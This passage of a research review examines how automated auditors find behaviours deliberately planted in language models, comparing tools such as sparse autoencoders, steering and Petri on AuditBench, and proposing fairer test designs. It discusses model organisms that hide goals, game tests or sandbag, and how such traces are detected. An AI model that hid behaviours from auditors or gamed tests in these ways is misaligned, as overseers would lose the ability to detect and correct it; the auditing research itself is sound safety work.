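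The comparison also gives the tools unequal resources. One call to an auxiliary-model tool can run 100 new prompts, and the investigator can add a hint about what to look for. The SAE tool always returns latents from the same 50 prompts, so the investigator cannot use it to follow up a suspicion. Its dictionary also comes from the original Llama model, without the planted behaviour, so it can describe that behaviour only through concepts the original model already used. Letting investigators run the SAE tool on their own prompts would make the comparison with the auxiliary-model tools fairer.

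*Pando* warns of the opposite error, crediting a tool that reads activations for something ordinary questions could have revealed. Confession steering, for example, returns both a normal and a steered answer to each prompt, so it also gives the investigator more text from the target. The proper control is an investigator without the tool who gets the same amount of text, all from ordinary answers.

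### The gap between a tool and an agent that uses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, they gave a tool's output to a language model and asked for ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a language model that knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and find three causes.

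Agents may not use the tool enough. The investigator never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The auxiliary-model version reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but with the plain version the investigator succeeded on these in only about 15% of runs. When prefilling, the investigator often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

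Tools can also distract investigators. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of those with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made targets admit to faults they did not have, which led investigators to follow false leads.

Finally, evidence of a hidden behaviour is easier to recognise if you already know what the behaviour is. On the model that returned expected test answers, the SAE tool listed a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the connection. The same problem arose with Petri, which does not use activations. Its summaries described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator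 mistook this for sycophancy.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose an agent calls a tool in a third of runs, the output contains good evidence 60% of the time, and the agent turns good evidence into a correct guess half the time. The tool leads to a discovery in 10% of runs (1/3 × 0.6 × 0.5). If in another 12% of runs the tool distracts the agent from a discovery the agent would otherwise have made, adding the tool lowers the success rate, even though its output is usually informative.

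### Tuning on held-out behaviours

Making activations readable to an agent involves many choices, such as how strongly to steer and which latents to leave out. Sheshadri and colleagues tried nine steering strengths, 11 thresholds for filtering SAE output and 15 for the logit lens. An auditor faces behaviour that the tool's builders didn't have in mind, so the final test should use new behaviours as well as new runs.

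The researchers used 12 models for tuning, covering six behaviours planted in both ways with the weaker confession training, and included these models in the main results. The activation tools helped on the document-trained models with weaker confession training, but six of those 14 models were used for tuning. The average gain of 6.7 points could in principle come from a gain of 15.6 points on those six and none on the other eight. The SAE success on AI regulation also comes from a tuning model. Reporting the other eight behaviours separately would show whether the gain carries over to models that weren't used for tuning.

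Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the same tools gave almost no gain on transcript-trained models, six of which were also in the tuning set. The settings came from the test of strong evidence rather than from full investigations, which saved a great deal of computing. However, a setting that produces more evidence may also produce output that an agent uses badly.

### Traces that planted behaviour leaves

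Planting a behaviour can make it artificially easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a single topic. They fed both versions 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions:

δⱼ = mean of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before), at position j

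They converted δⱼ into related words and also used it as a steering vector. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, both methods produced text about cakes and recipes, although the web text was unrelated to baking.

They then asked an agent based on GPT-5 to identify what each of 33 models had learned. With the activation differences and five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. It did so for 82% with the activation differences alone, and for only 39% with 50 questions but no activation differences.

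Minder and colleagues read this seemingly large win for interpretability as a warning about such test models. Every training example shared a topic, so the model could reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time, even on unrelated text. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, the agents' average grade fell below the level that counted as finding the broad subject. The mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, sometimes considerably. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no detectable traces.

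In AuditBench, ordinary conversations made up half of the transcript-trained models' training data, and the activation tools barely helped on these models. This fits the explanation, although the two planting methods also differ in other ways.

A newer tool depends even more on planted behaviours. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained one LoRA adapter that makes each model describe its own. With this adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. The current version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point. The two papers may have tested different versions of the models, because Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the KTO training data, retrained the affected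 models and repeated their experiments.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested a case closer to a natural behaviour. Normally, they train the adapter on a clean model and then use it to describe a behaviour added later. For two behaviours, they instead trained an adapter on a model that already had the behaviour. The share of answers that described it fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This is still better than the 0% without an adapter, but the drop suggests that results on newly planted behaviours overstate how well the method would find behaviours that were present before the adapter was trained.

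Planting a behaviour can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. This does not overturn the main AuditBench results, which use Llama models. But if a model hardly shows its planted behaviour, failing to find that behaviour is weak evidence against a tool.

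One way to avoid these problems is to test tools on behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures how much a tool helps an agent predict a model's behaviour, and checks explanations with counterfactual experiments. An experimenter can change one detail of a prompt and see whether the model's answer changes, which provides a ground truth without any special training. However, this tests explanations of a behaviour someone has already picked out, not whether an investigator would have noticed it.

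### The investigator and the scoring

The results also depend on who investigates. A more capable agent might make better use of plain text completion or SAE latents, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools and agents to narrow. Such an agent might also find more by chatting, which would leave less for any tool to add. Minder and colleagues found that replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference, but that activation differences helped a weaker agent even more. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that automated audits can also be sensitive to the background material the auditor receives. A benefit measured with one agent may therefore not carry over to another agent or to a person.

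An AuditBench investigator gets ten guesses and is not penalised for wrong ones. Some of the behaviours are common complaints about chatbots, such as flattery and agreeing with users who are wrong, so a list of ten standard complaints would sometimes contain the right answer. Running the investigator on the original Llama model and comparing its guesses with the 14 behaviours would show how often this happens.

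False alarms also matter in practice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless decoys and counted false accusations, but it had only one team of investigators, too few to estimate detection rates. Anthropic has also mixed two harmless models with three altered ones in a blind test of a human auditor working with an automated agent.

### A design for testing tools together

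AuditBench adds one tool at a time, so it cannot show whether two tools complement each other, but its counts suggest that Petri and chat might. On the four models that defer to users, the investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 with chat alone. On the four that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 with Petri and 60 with chat alone. Across both behaviours, the totals are almost equal, at 78 of 128 runs with Petri and 77 with chat alone.

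If an auditor pools the guesses from two independent runs, the probability that both runs miss is the product of their failure rates. The following table assumes the four models with the same behaviour are equally difficult.

| Runs | Defers to users | Protects animals | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with chat alone | 27% | 94% | 60% |
| One with Petri | 64% | 58% | 61% |
| Two with chat alone | 46% | 100% | 73% |
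| Two with Petri | 87% | 82% | 85% |
| One of each | 74% | 97% | 85% |

One run with each tool looks much better than a single run with either, but two runs with Petri do just as well on average. The control for a combination must therefore have the same number of runs and guesses, just as a combined ensemble needs an equally large ensemble of baselines as its control. The calculation also covers separate runs whose guesses someone pools afterwards. An agent with both tools in the same run could use one to check the other, or could be distracted by one from using the other.

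A test of complementarity would compare four conditions: chat alone, chat with tool A, chat with tool B, and chat with both. If S is the success rate, tool A adds S(A and B) − S(B) for someone who already has tool B. It would also need the following:

1. A fixed budget. Every condition should allow the same number of guesses, tokens and answers from the target. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which tests auditors on planted medical biases, charges two of the auditor's 15 turns for each use of an interpretability tool.
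2. A placebo. Some investigators should receive tool output from a different target model. If this lowers the success rate, the tool distracts. The difference between real and placebo output measures what the information itself is worth.
3. New behaviours, planted in several ways and checked beforehand, along with some harmless models. No one should have tuned a tool on them.
4. At least two different investigator models.
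5. Intervals calculated over behaviours instead of runs.

Testing every combination of 12 tools would take 4,096 configurations. A smaller first experiment would pair each of the five activation tools with the best AuditBench tool, which is text completion with an auxiliary model. At 896 runs each, the five new configurations would take 4,480 runs. They would test whether access to activations helps an auditor who already has good prompting tools find anything more.

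### Exploring datasets with SAEs

SAEs can also help people explore large collections of text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, run each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which SAE latents it activates. The texts can come from any source, including other language models, so success shows that the latents are useful labels for text, but not that they explain the model that wrote it.

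The sparse autoencoder (SAE) method compares two datasets by looking for latents that are active in many more texts in one than in the other. The competing method has a language model read pairs of texts, list differences and summarise the most common ones. The SAE method found properties whose frequency differed more between the datasets, and it cost between a half and an eighth as much. Much of the saving comes from computing each text's latents once and reusing them in later comparisons.

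They also looked for unexpected combinations of properties. For latents i and j, they calculated

NPMI = log(p(i,j) / (p(i)p(j))) / (−log p(i,j))

where p(i) is the share of texts that activate latent i and p(i,j) the share that activate both. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always occur together. They kept pairs with a high score and dissimilar descriptions, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

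In one test, ten texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, were hidden among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model given all the texts at once found them when the texts were in some random orders but not others. This baseline may be weak, because the SAE labels every text separately while the language model has to find ten texts in a thousand. A stronger baseline would have a cheap language model label each text, then count combinations as the SAE method does.

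The score also has a weakness, because two latents score 1 even if they are active together on a single text and nowhere else. With 65,536 latents there are more than two billion pairs, so a person still has to inspect the results, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. On real data, their method did uncover something in the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. Mathematical problems in a particular format had led the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers.

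The SAE used in this work had descriptions for only 61,521 latents. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many harmful ones. Their removal hardly matters for sorting films by genre, but it could matter to an auditor. AuditBench used Goodfire's SAE for the same Llama model, so missing descriptions may have contributed to the SAE's poor results there.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the SAE method with an improved language-model baseline. Both methods proposed differences between two models based on the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. The researchers then tested each proposal on 500 new prompts. A proposal's frequency is the share of prompts on which the proposed difference appears, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the difference points to the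 right model.

They separated the two because a simple difference in frequency combines them into one number. A difference that appears on 5% of prompts and always points to the right model gives a net difference of 5 points. So does one that appears on every prompt but is right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The two methods were about equally accurate, and their proposals applied about equally often. The SAE method tended to describe details, such as more frequent use of the characters that form tables, while the language model described the same change as using tables to organise information. The language model also reported that one fine-tuned model gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, which the SAE method missed. The SAE method described a newer Gemini model's greater use of mathematical notation more explicitly. SAEs had earlier been better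 at finding larger differences, but they had no clear overall lead against the improved baseline. This study did not repeat the cost comparison.

Neither method found that one model had learned to assume its user was a woman. The researchers later checked the model's answers and found that it never stated this assumption in response to their prompts. No method that reads only those answers could have found it, but one that reads the model's own activations might have.
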